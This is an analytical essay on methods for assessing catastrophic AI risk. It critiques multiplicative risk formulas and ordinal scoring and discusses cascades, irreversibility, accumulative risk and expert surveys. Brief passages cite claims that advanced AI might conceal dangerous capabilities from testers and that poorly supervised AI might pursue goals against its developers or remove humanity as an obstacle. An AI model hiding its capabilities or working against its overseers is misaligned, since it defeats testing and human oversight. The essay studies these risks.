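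An attacker who learns the analysts' conclusions can make them false. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. If the attacker avoids the top two because they are probably well defended, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, the middle one becomes the most likely. A different attacker might attempt whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one. The same formula works better for earthquakes, partly because they do not react to risk assessments.

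Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers may know things that the defenders do not. Brown and Cox illustrate this with two plans, A and B, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B 60 per cent. The defenders can protect one plan's target heavily, which cuts the death toll there to 100,000, or protect both targets lightly, which cuts the death toll at each to 200,000.

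If the attackers know no more than the defenders, they will attack B, so the defenders should protect B heavily. But if the attackers can find out in advance whether attacking B would work, they will attack B when it would (60 per cent of the time) and otherwise try A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success. The best defence is then to protect both targets.

| | Lives saved on average by protecting B heavily | Lives saved on average by protecting both lightly |
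|---|---|---|
| The attackers cannot test their plans | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| The attackers can test plan B | 540,000 | 576,000 |

An AI model could have this effect. If attackers could use it to find out which of their plans would fail, the expected toll in the absence of defences would rise from 600,000 to 720,000, even though neither plan would be any more likely to work. A test that measured only how much the model improved each plan would not detect this increase.

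Brown and Cox add that better information for attackers may sometimes help the defender. If the attackers could test both plans, they would give up in the 28 per cent of cases in which neither would work. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk to the defender, but the expected toll without defences is still 720,000, because there are fewer attacks but all of them succeed.

In some AI scenarios, the adversary might be the AI system itself. Stelling and colleagues note that advanced systems might conceal dangerous capabilities from testers. The result of a capability test would then depend partly on what the system had inferred about the test, much as a terrorist's choice of target depends on how well each target is defended.

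Cox proposes that analysts work out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the least harm after that reply. In the hospital example, this would show that protecting the large suppliers pushes the group towards water companies. The method requires analysts to know roughly what the attackers want and can do. If analysts don't know what the attackers might learn, Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of probabilities that fits the facts and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across those sets is smallest.

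### The formula as a checklist

Supporters of the security formula claim less for it. Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article Brown and Cox were answering, called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell later complained that the critics relied on toy examples and overlooked that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that no analyst can account for knowledge that only the attackers have. Both replies are sound, but invented examples cannot show how often the formula misleads in practice. Brown and Cox nevertheless concluded that analysts should stop using it.

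A National Research Council committee called the three parts a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk, and recommended that DHS keep using them while recognising how complex each one is. But it judged multiplying them together an inadequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism, because the parts depend on one another.

This distinction holds up mathematically. For a single kind of attack, the expected loss equals

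probability of attack × probability of success if attacked × average loss if successful

and this is exactly true, whatever the correlations, as long as each term takes account of the ones before it. If the criminals attack suppliers at random, most of their successes will be against large suppliers, so the average toll of a successful attack is about 87 deaths, not 60. Multiplying 0.3 by 87 gives the correct answer of 26. The ministry went wrong because it used the average toll across all suppliers, including the ones that attackers usually fail to break into.

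The National Research Council accepts that analysts could in principle estimate such conditional probabilities and multiply them. But a product cannot represent feedback, where a change in one part alters another, as when better protection at hospitals leads attackers to choose other targets. Feedback occurs even with flood defences, since a new levee encourages people to build behind it, and a flood that breaks through then does more damage.

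The formula can also serve as a checklist that shows which parts an assessor has left out. In 2008 FEMA awarded more than $7 billion in security and disaster grants, more than half of it through programmes that used some form of risk analysis. FEMA had neither the staff nor the time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1.0 for all of them, which removed one of the formula's three parts from the calculation. It gave threat a weight of only 20 per cent in most programmes, and population dominated its measure of consequence. The National Research Council concluded that FEMA was, roughly speaking, using population as a stand-in for risk.

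The same check reveals a gap in AI developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 10 of the 12 companies at 10 per cent or less for monitoring changes in risk outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more capable.

An assessor can also keep the parts separate and leave the final judgement to others. For a 2007 study of pandemic influenza, government analysts chose seven scenarios. For each one, they estimated how many people would fall ill or die, how many would miss work, and how their absence would affect power, water and other services. They did not combine the results into one measure of risk. Officials could see where each estimate came from, but had to weigh the scenarios themselves.

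### Multiplying scores

When assessors lack real quantities, they often give each part a score, for example from 1 for "very low" to 4 for "high", and multiply the scores. Such scores are ordinal, which means that they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. A likelihood score of 4 means "more likely than 3", not "four times as likely as 1".

Suppose each step on the two scales below stands for a tenfold increase, as is common when harms range from a few deaths to many thousands.

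| Yearly likelihood (score) | Deaths (score) | Product of scores | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (1) | 10,000 (4) | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 (2) | 1,000 (3) | 6 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 (2) | 100 (2) | 4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 (4) | 10 (1) | 4 | 1 |

The risk in the second row has a product 50 per cent higher than the first, although both cause one expected death a year. The third has the same product as the first but causes a tenth of the expected deaths. On scales with tenfold steps, assessors should add the scores, not multiply them. The sums here are 5, 5, 4 and 5, which match the order of expected deaths. But addition works only because every step is the same size, and the steps may not be equal on scales that use words such as "rare" and "serious".

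The chipmaker Nvidia multiplies scores in its framework for AI risk. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, explain that the company gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Part | Feature | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
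| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The most serious problem is that "severity" covers how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, but not how many people it harms. A permanent, instantaneous fault that deletes one customer's photographs gets the highest severity score, the same as one that kills a million people.

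Very different hazards can also receive the same total. A hidden flaw that could cause a catastrophe might have a very low frequency and be permanent, instantaneous, latent and random, which scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A recurring nuisance might have a high frequency and be intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform, which scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

The choice of numbers also affects the ranking. If the nuisance had only a medium frequency, it would score 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, below the hidden flaw's 16. Numbering the four frequencies 1, 2, 5 and 8 instead of Nvidia's 1, 2, 3 and 4 would keep their order, but the same nuisance would then score 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 and rank above the flaw.

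Simkin and colleagues also include a template showing how engineers might record their work. It gives disinformation an initial score of 49, which no combination of scores in Nvidia's own table can produce, since the three highest possible totals are 64, 48 and 40. Three safeguards then reduce the score to 5: blocking harmful prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and adding a hidden watermark to its output. Engineers cannot infer from this that the risk has fallen by about 90 per cent, because a fall in frequency from "high" to "very low" always divides the total by four, whether the hazard has become ten or a thousand times less likely.

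Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact size of a score means little, since people perceive risk differently. They think it is more useful to compare scores across models and types of risk, so that engineers can weigh one safeguard against another. Multiplying ordinal scores undermines these comparisons. Stelling and colleagues call the scoring sophisticated, but find that it has no apparent connection to any scenario of how harm would occur.

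Besides the score, Nvidia uses a preliminary assessment that rates each model from 1 to 5 on its use, its capabilities and how independently it acts. The highest of the three ratings determines how closely the company supervises the model. Any of the most advanced models would get a 5, so an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, would have to approve a detailed assessment of it. Nvidia said in the same document that it was not developing such models at the time. Taking the highest rating avoids the problems of multiplication, but it treats a model that is dangerous in one respect like one that is dangerous in all three.

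Decimal places can make a score look more exact than it is. DHS analysts used invented data for central Chicago to illustrate a regional index in which a higher score means less vulnerability. The index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, which they reported as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The National Research Council could not tell whether the 31 per cent referred to expected deaths, expected costs or neither. If each index could be wrong by 20 per cent, the true scores might be 63 before and 55 afterwards, which would suggest that the improvements had made the area less secure.

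The grid that Novelli and colleagues use avoids multiplication, but its likelihood bands are too wide for catastrophes. Each band covers 20 percentage points, and the grid does not specify the period over which likelihood is measured. A "major" harm with a likelihood below 20 per cent counts as a "limited" risk, while a "light" harm with a likelihood of 60 to 80 per cent counts as a "high" one. The 2 per cent chance of a pathogen attack would therefore rank below a probable light harm, and it would stay in the same category if it rose to 19 per cent. Novelli and colleagues designed the grid for violations of rights by AI systems in courts, workplaces and similar settings, where harms are more frequent. They acknowledge that others might assign different risk levels to some of its cells.

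They then use ordinal scores of 1, 2, 4 or 16 to check whether the rules for a category are proportionate. They multiply the degree to which the rules interfere with the AI system's purpose by the general importance of that purpose, then divide the result by a similar product for the right that the rules protect. They suggest that the answer should be between 1 and 4.

For the system that predicts reoffending, the calculation is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is just inside the range. If the general importance of the protected right were 2 instead of 4, the result would be 8, and the system would need a different category. But the scores double at each step except the last, which goes from 4 to 16. If the top score were 8 instead, the result would be 4 even with the importance at 2, and the system could keep its category. Whether the category changes therefore depends on the choice of top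 score, which no fact about the AI system can settle.

Novelli and colleagues say they use numbers mainly for clarity and that an assessor could make the comparison without them. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Novelli and a partly different group of co-authors describe weighing benefits against harms as a qualitative judgement. This removes the false precision, but two assessors who agree on every fact about a system can still place it in different categories.

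## Amplification, suddenness and irreversibility

Estimates of hazard, exposure and vulnerability usually describe a risk at a single moment, but harm develops over time. A failure at one hospital may spread to others (amplification). Harm may also grow faster than people can respond (suddenness) or be impossible to repair (irreversibility).

Frameworks add these features to identify risks that people must address in advance, because a first disaster would leave them little chance to learn from it. The EU's code of practice lists similar features among the characteristics of a systemic risk, and OpenAI considers whether a harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. But adding features can lead to double counting. For example, if an assessor counts every hospital that a computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines) could reach, and then raises the risk level because the worm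 spreads, the assessor has counted the same hospitals twice.

### Four kinds of amplification

Copying is the simplest form of amplification. Suppose pharmacists at 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making the same dosing mistake. About ten hospitals will make it, and the chance that more than 50 do is practically zero. Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals replace the pharmacist's check with the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes the mistake. The expected number of affected hospitals is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 make the mistake at once. An assessor who examined the hospitals one at a time would miss the change, because the risk at each is the same as before.

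A cascade occurs when one failure causes others. A power cut may shut down a phone network, for example, which then leaves ambulance crews without directions. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. One initial failure leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*², and so on, so the average total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if *r* is 0.9 and 100 if *r* is 0.99. The formula works only if *r* is below 1. Above that, each round of failures is larger on average than the one before, and the cascade may continue until no systems are left to disrupt or somebody stops it.

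When *r* is close to 1, small errors in estimating it lead to large errors in the average total. If an assessor estimates *r* at 0.9 but the true value could be between 0.85 and 0.95, the average total could be between about 7 and 20. For the same reason, modest reductions in *r* help a lot. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average total, from 10 to 5.

Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. If *r* is 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 41 per cent of initial failures cause no others, while about 4 per cent lead to a total of more than 50. Someone who had watched a few harmless failures could easily conclude that the system was safe.

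An assessor can work out *r* from exposure and vulnerability. If each system supports nine others, and each of those has a 10 per cent chance of failing when it loses that support, each failure causes an average of 0.9 further failures, so *r* is 0.9. The assessment therefore does not need a separate component for cascades, but an assessor working from a list of exposed systems will miss them unless the list also records which systems depend on which.

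Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI systems could spread failures. In an error cascade, other systems build on one system's mistake and enlarge it. In a feedback loop, a disturbance travels round a network and returns larger each time. The formula assumes *r* stays the same, so it would understate the harm from a feedback loop in which every round weakens the remaining systems.

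Chin contrasts such "non-linear" paths with linear ones, and classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as linear. That describes the path from the AI model to the attack well enough, but if the weapon is a contagious pathogen, the harm after release is non-linear because each infected person can infect others. Chin also treats second-order effects separately. If AI caused mass unemployment that led to political instability, the instability would be a second-order effect even without a feedback loop.

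AI can also worsen a danger that existed without it. Suppose it raises the number of attempted attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each success by 50 per cent each. Expected harm then rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times its former level, although none of the three increases looks dramatic. An assessor who has estimated all three with AI included should not multiply the result by a further "AI factor", because the estimates already include the amplification.

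The fourth kind of amplification lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. Suppose a model has 10 million users, and one in a million, or ten people, would release a pathogen if they could. If the model gave each of them a 1 per cent chance of success in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release would be nearly 10 per cent. A random survey of 10,000 users would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any of the ten, so assessors can learn almost nothing about this risk from the behaviour of typical users. The harm per attack belongs under hazard and exposure, but the assessor also needs to know how many people could now carry out an attack.

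### AI in nuclear, biological, cyber and military risk

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) looks for these effects in four areas of security. The federation (FAS), a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, held six roundtables in 2025 and 2026, and more than 300 people took part in its workshops. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work.

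The federation's main finding is that AI has so far multiplied existing dangers rather than created new categories of harm. The federation organises the evidence by the three parts of the security formula, but treats the formula as a rule of thumb and cites Cox's objections to it.

| Area | What AI could amplify | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The search for dangerous pathogens, changes that help them spread, and planning of a release | Laboratory skill and access to materials |
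| Nuclear and radiological | Planning of attacks with radioactive material or on nuclear sites | Access to the material; AI is unlikely to help terrorists build an advanced nuclear weapon soon |
| Cyber | The discovery of software flaws and the writing of programs that exploit them | Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws |
| Military | The speed at which commanders detect threats and choose a response | Human checks, if there is time for them |

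The Federation of American Scientists regards cyberattacks as perhaps the most immediate route to a worst case, because attackers can automate much of the work and damage to an electricity grid can spread to communications, the economy and military readiness. Even without AI, the NotPetya malware copied itself well beyond its original target in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage.

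In a military crisis, the federation worries more about people acting on an AI system's output than about a machine starting a war by itself. An AI warning system might mistake a fault for an attack, and its speed might push commanders to act before anyone has checked the warning. They might then strike a command centre that the enemy uses for both conventional and nuclear forces, which the enemy could read as the start of a nuclear attack. Each step makes the next more likely, so an assessor who examined the warning system, the commanders and the enemy separately could rate all three as fairly safe and miss the risk they pose together.

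The study explains how such a chain could happen but does not estimate its frequency or probability. The federation describes the study as a synthesis of discussions in which it did not seek consensus. The study also acknowledges that there are few, if any, real cases of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear or near-nuclear crisis to check its argument against.

The Federation of American Scientists identifies one situation in which threat and vulnerability start to merge. Normally an attacker is the threat and a gap in security is the vulnerability. But if developers train an AI system badly and supervise it poorly, it may come to pursue aims that conflict with theirs. The weakness in their oversight has then produced the attacker. An assessor who had already rated the threat, assuming that all attackers were human, would have to rate it again.

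### Hazards with escalation potential

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, started from a much broader catalogue of 302 hazards, from pesticides to meteorites, that the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council had compiled. They asked specialists which of these hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 of the responses. Their guideline for a global catastrophe was the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, about 100 times the toll of COVID-19.

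They selected the ten hazards on which the specialists agreed most:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

All 26 respondents who gave a view on armed conflict thought it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 thought so and 39 did not. Respondents named AI and climate change as missing from the catalogue. Stauffer and colleagues concluded that both could create or amplify other hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities.

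Agreement that a hazard could escalate does not measure how likely it is to escalate. Specialists might all accept that one hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, yet split evenly over whether a far more dangerous one could. Each result was also based on few responses. Stauffer and colleagues excluded only hazards with fewer than five responses, so a hazard could have ranked as high as armed conflict because five people agreed.

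They drew ten shared characteristics from the selected hazards and from climate change and AI. Six affect the size of the harm, and an assessor could record most of them under the basic parts.

| Characteristic | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Hazard and exposure, if the assessor tracks how they change over time |
| Global reach | Exposure |
| Cascading effects | Exposure and vulnerability, if the assessor records how systems depend on each other |
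| Irreversible changes to society | Capacity to cope, if it includes long-term recovery |
| Overwhelmed emergency services | Capacity to cope |
| Loss of trust and cooperation | Capacity to cope |

The other four are uncertainty, shared responsibility among governments, technological origins and newness. They help explain why a risk is hard to study or govern, but they do not make it larger, since a new and poorly understood hazard may turn out to be harmless.

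Stauffer and colleagues did not check whether hazards that did not escalate also had these characteristics. Many disease outbreaks that stay small also grow exponentially at first, so exponential growth alone cannot identify a future catastrophe. The list is more useful for finding what Stauffer and colleagues call "circuit-breaker" actions, which slow or stop an escalation. For example, isolating an infected computer network lowers *r* even if nobody yet knows who attacked it or how.

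### How fast is sudden?

A harm is sudden only in comparison with the time people need to respond. If it doubles at regular intervals, the amount after a time *t* is

harm = initial harm × 2^(t/d)

where *d* is the doubling time. Suppose malware has infected five computers in a hospital and the number doubles every day. If technicians isolate the network after 3 days, the number has grown 8-fold, to 40. If they take 10 days, it has grown 1,024-fold, to 5,120, provided that the hospital has that many computers.

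| The harm doubles every | The response takes | Growth before the response |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3 days | 8-fold |
| Day | 10 days | 1,024-fold |
| Week | 10 days | About 2.7-fold |
| Year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |

If a government takes ten years to pass a law against a harm that doubles every year, the harm grows by the same factor as malware that doubles daily and goes unchecked for ten days. A score for speed of onset, such as the one in Nvidia's framework, is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how long the response will take.

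The basic parts already account for suddenness if the assessor has measured both the speed of the hazard and the time it takes to respond. Often only the speed is available. An estimate of capacity to cope may count hospital beds or security staff without recording how long people need to detect an attack, agree on what to do and do it. A separate question about suddenness can prompt the assessor to find the missing response time.

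AI can help attackers move faster, but it can also help defenders detect them sooner. In the hospital example, isolating the network after 7 days instead of 10 would cut the growth from 1,024-fold to 128-fold. The Federation of American Scientists recommends giving trusted defenders early access to new AI tools so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

The federation worries about the time available to respond to a biological attack as well as about the pathogen. Health officials already struggle to detect natural outbreaks early, and they would have less warning if attackers could use AI to get from an idea to a usable agent faster. They might also lose time working out whether an outbreak was natural, especially if their data were poor.

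A faster response is not always safer. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system, which used no modern AI, reported an American missile launch that had not taken place. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. The Federation of American Scientists cites the incident to show how hard it is to interpret ambiguous signals, and argues that AI could make this harder because analysts often cannot trace how a model produced its output. It also warns that faster systems leave people less time to check. Staff who disconnect a hospital network on a false alarm lose a few hours of work and can then reconnect it, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch.

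### Separating suddenness from irreversibility

A harm can be sudden but reversible. If a faulty AI-written update shut down a country's card payments one afternoon, millions of people would notice at once, but engineers could restore the service by evening and customers would make most of their missed purchases later.

Harm can also be irreversible without being sudden. Suppose families gradually stop passing on a minority language because their AI assistants work only in larger ones. The last fluent speaker might die 60 years later. There would never have been an emergency, but any part of the language that nobody had recorded would be lost permanently.

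The Federation of American Scientists partly merges the two features by sorting harm by size, timing and "systemic depth". Timing runs from immediate, short-lived effects to delayed, persistent ones. A nuclear strike would be both immediate and persistent, so it has no clear place on that scale. Systemic depth also includes how lasting the harm is and how easily people can remedy it, so persistence affects two of the three measures.

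The term "irreversible" is more useful when it describes harm from which a society cannot recover than when it covers any permanent loss to anyone. Every death is irreversible, so the broader definition would apply to every outcome that passes a threshold in deaths and could not distinguish between them. Even with the narrower definition, it is easy to confuse permanent damage with damage that lasts a long time. Stauffer and colleagues use the destruction and displacement caused by international wars as an example of irreversible change, but many countries have rebuilt after such a war.

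Whether irreversibility adds information depends partly on the period over which the assessor counts harm. Imagine that an attack costs a region $1 billion of output a year. If the region recovers after two years, it loses $2 billion. If it never recovers, it loses $5 billion in the first five years and $50 billion in the first fifty. The permanent loss is therefore 2.5 times as large as the temporary one over five years, and 25 times as large over fifty. An assessor could capture this difference by counting harm over a longer period, without adding irreversibility as a separate feature, but few people can forecast a region's economy fifty years ahead.

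Irreversibility also affects how much evidence people should want before they act. A decision that is reversible in principle can become irreversible in practice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leaders who have ordered a strike or publicly blamed another country may refuse to back down, even after learning they were wrong, because a reversal would look weak.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

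Most early writing on existential risk from AI assumed that the catastrophe would be sudden. In a typical story, a superintelligent system pursues a goal its designers gave it and removes humanity as an obstacle. Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive risk and defines it as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment.

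Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up over years and weaken society until another event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change works similarly, since each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may do permanent damage.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, none of them an existential threat alone |
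| Spread | Rapidly through almost every part of society | Through particular sectors, whose problems then make each other worse |
| Course | Quick, with little to slow it down | Gradual, with partial recoveries, until a trigger causes collapse |

Kasirzadeh illustrates how this might happen with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings are so common that people no longer know what to believe, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot cooperate because years of disinformation have destroyed trust. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

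The earlier disruptions raise vulnerability and reduce capacity to cope, and the blackout that follows is the hazard. Liu and colleagues similarly argued that a modest shock could destroy a fragile society. Kasirzadeh adds a way for AI to create the fragility as well as the shock. An assessor could describe this with hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but only by reassessing vulnerability over the years and including the effects of other AI systems on it.

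The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability. One objection is that past collapses did not end humanity. Kasirzadeh replies, much as Liu and colleagues do, that the world is now far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

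Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it reflects how AI affects society, and proposes better monitoring and computer simulations. These proposals answer the charge that the theory is useless, but they also imply that researchers do not yet have the tools to test it.

### Do slow harms leave time to respond?

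A framework that tracks only sudden harms could miss accumulative risk. In the 2040 scenario, it would count the blackout but not the years of fraud, surveillance and unemployment that made the blackout so destructive. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains that such harms are easy to overlook because they may develop through repeated use and feedback between systems, without any single event clearly breaking a safety requirement. For example, a chatbot could do damage over thousands of conversations even if each of its answers would pass a safety test.

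Some people who doubt that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe still think AI could do severe harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses their view that this harm could come as a "slow-moving disaster", in which AI gradually worsens existing problems or magnifies the effects of bad human decisions. They think serious harm short of extinction is more likely than an AI takeover. If they are right, a test that selected for suddenness would direct attention to the less likely danger.

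The usual defence of such a test is that slow harms leave time to respond. Governments can study them, pass laws and change course if the laws fail, so they have less need to prepare before the first harm occurs. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives this defence some support in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes harm worse but leave out the feedback that would limit it. As AI took jobs or weakened democracy, people would organise and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process.

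This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but opposition does not always help. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Jedlička also accepts that the reaction to AI could itself be disruptive. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect a transformative AI system to arrive soon could set off a social upheaval before it exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Slow technical progress could therefore still lead to a sudden crisis.

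Time to respond also helps little if the important choices come early. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step as AI systems replace them. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out in 2002 that even when an existential disaster unfolds slowly, early decisions may determine whether it becomes inevitable. For example, a government might have thirty years before the worst effects but only five to prevent them.

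Slow harm may also weaken the people and institutions that would have to respond. Suppose hospitals let AI set drug doses and stop training pharmacists to check them. After fifteen years, most of the pharmacists who could recognise a pattern of errors have retired. If training replacements takes seven years, the hospitals cannot quickly restore those checks, however gradually they lost them. A society that has lost trust in its elections or its news would face a similar difficulty, because it needs trust in both to reach agreement that something is wrong.

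Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for decisive and accumulative risk. For decisive risk, governments would centrally supervise the most advanced AI projects, much as they try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and would prepare a joint emergency response. For accumulative risk, regulators in each sector would watch for gradual damage and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks.

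Those regulators would need to compare how long people will take to notice a harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out with how long they have before the damage becomes permanent. If the response would take longer, regulators need to act in advance, whether the harm takes a day or a generation. This comparison would apply to both the malware and the pharmacists, but it is very hard to estimate when the damage will become permanent. Kasirzadeh lists finding signals that a society is approaching that point as an open research question.

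## What expert surveys and structured assessments have found

Assessors depend on expert judgement for the parts of a risk that nobody can yet measure, such as how close a society is to permanent damage or how likely attackers are to choose a particular hospital. They can ask a large panel to rate many risks, as Saeri and colleagues did in a survey published in June 2026, or a small team can trace in detail how one AI system might cause harm. With either method, it is hard to tell whether the estimates are accurate.

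### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others, and the written reasons can reveal that two people have read a question differently. The 272 experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw the spread of the panel's answers, the comments and AI-written summaries of those comments, and could then revise their ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

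The researchers recruited participants from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, through nominations by other participants, through a form open to volunteers, and through professional networks. Each participant needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

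The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency (difficulty understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions).

For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over the five harm levels. Suppose an expert gave 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 40 to substantial, 20 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. That expert would be estimating a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2030, and an average severity of 3 on the scale from 1 to 5.

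The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no further safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or comparable harm. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

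| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

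"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and influence in a few hands.

Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigations: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent. All 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. Several experts said these risks persist because their causes lie outside any AI model. One argued that power centralisation is hard to reduce because the companies that develop AI are best placed to profit from it, and that no technical safeguard can change this.

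The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high. It fell by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics, and by 8 points, to 9 per cent, for AI systems pursuing their own goals. Saeri and colleagues suggest three explanations, which the survey cannot distinguish between: the experts may consider these risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high estimate may have more room to fall.

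The order of the five risks means little, since only 0.05 points of average severity separate them. The order also changed when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Among them, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent power centralisation and 22.1 per cent large-scale disinformation and surveillance. No risk was chosen by as many as a third of the experts. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth in this list but twentieth by severity.

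### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, where vulnerability meant exposure plus sensitivity. AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people and organisations that AI affects indirectly) received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. The high ratings for affected stakeholders are unsurprising, since the group is defined as those whom AI affects. Developers mostly received 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that supply computing power or data mostly received 2.

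The experts considered information (which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. They gave health care a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and excessive reliance on AI. Hospitality, farming, manufacturing and the arts received lower ratings, usually 2 or 3.

Grouping organisations into broad sectors can hide the vulnerable ones. The survey grouped charities and religious groups with hotels and restaurants. One expert objected that attacks on charities can do more harm than attacks on other organisations, because charities hold data about people in danger. A 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross compromised the records of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

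The ratings for responsibility were almost the reverse, with experts giving 4 or 5 to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but only 2 or 3 to affected stakeholders. Saeri and colleagues describe this gap as a form of moral hazard, in which those who could reduce a risk do not bear most of the harm. Airline passengers and patients also depend on other people's precautions, but aviation and medicine have compulsory standards, inspections and liability laws. A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with everyone else.

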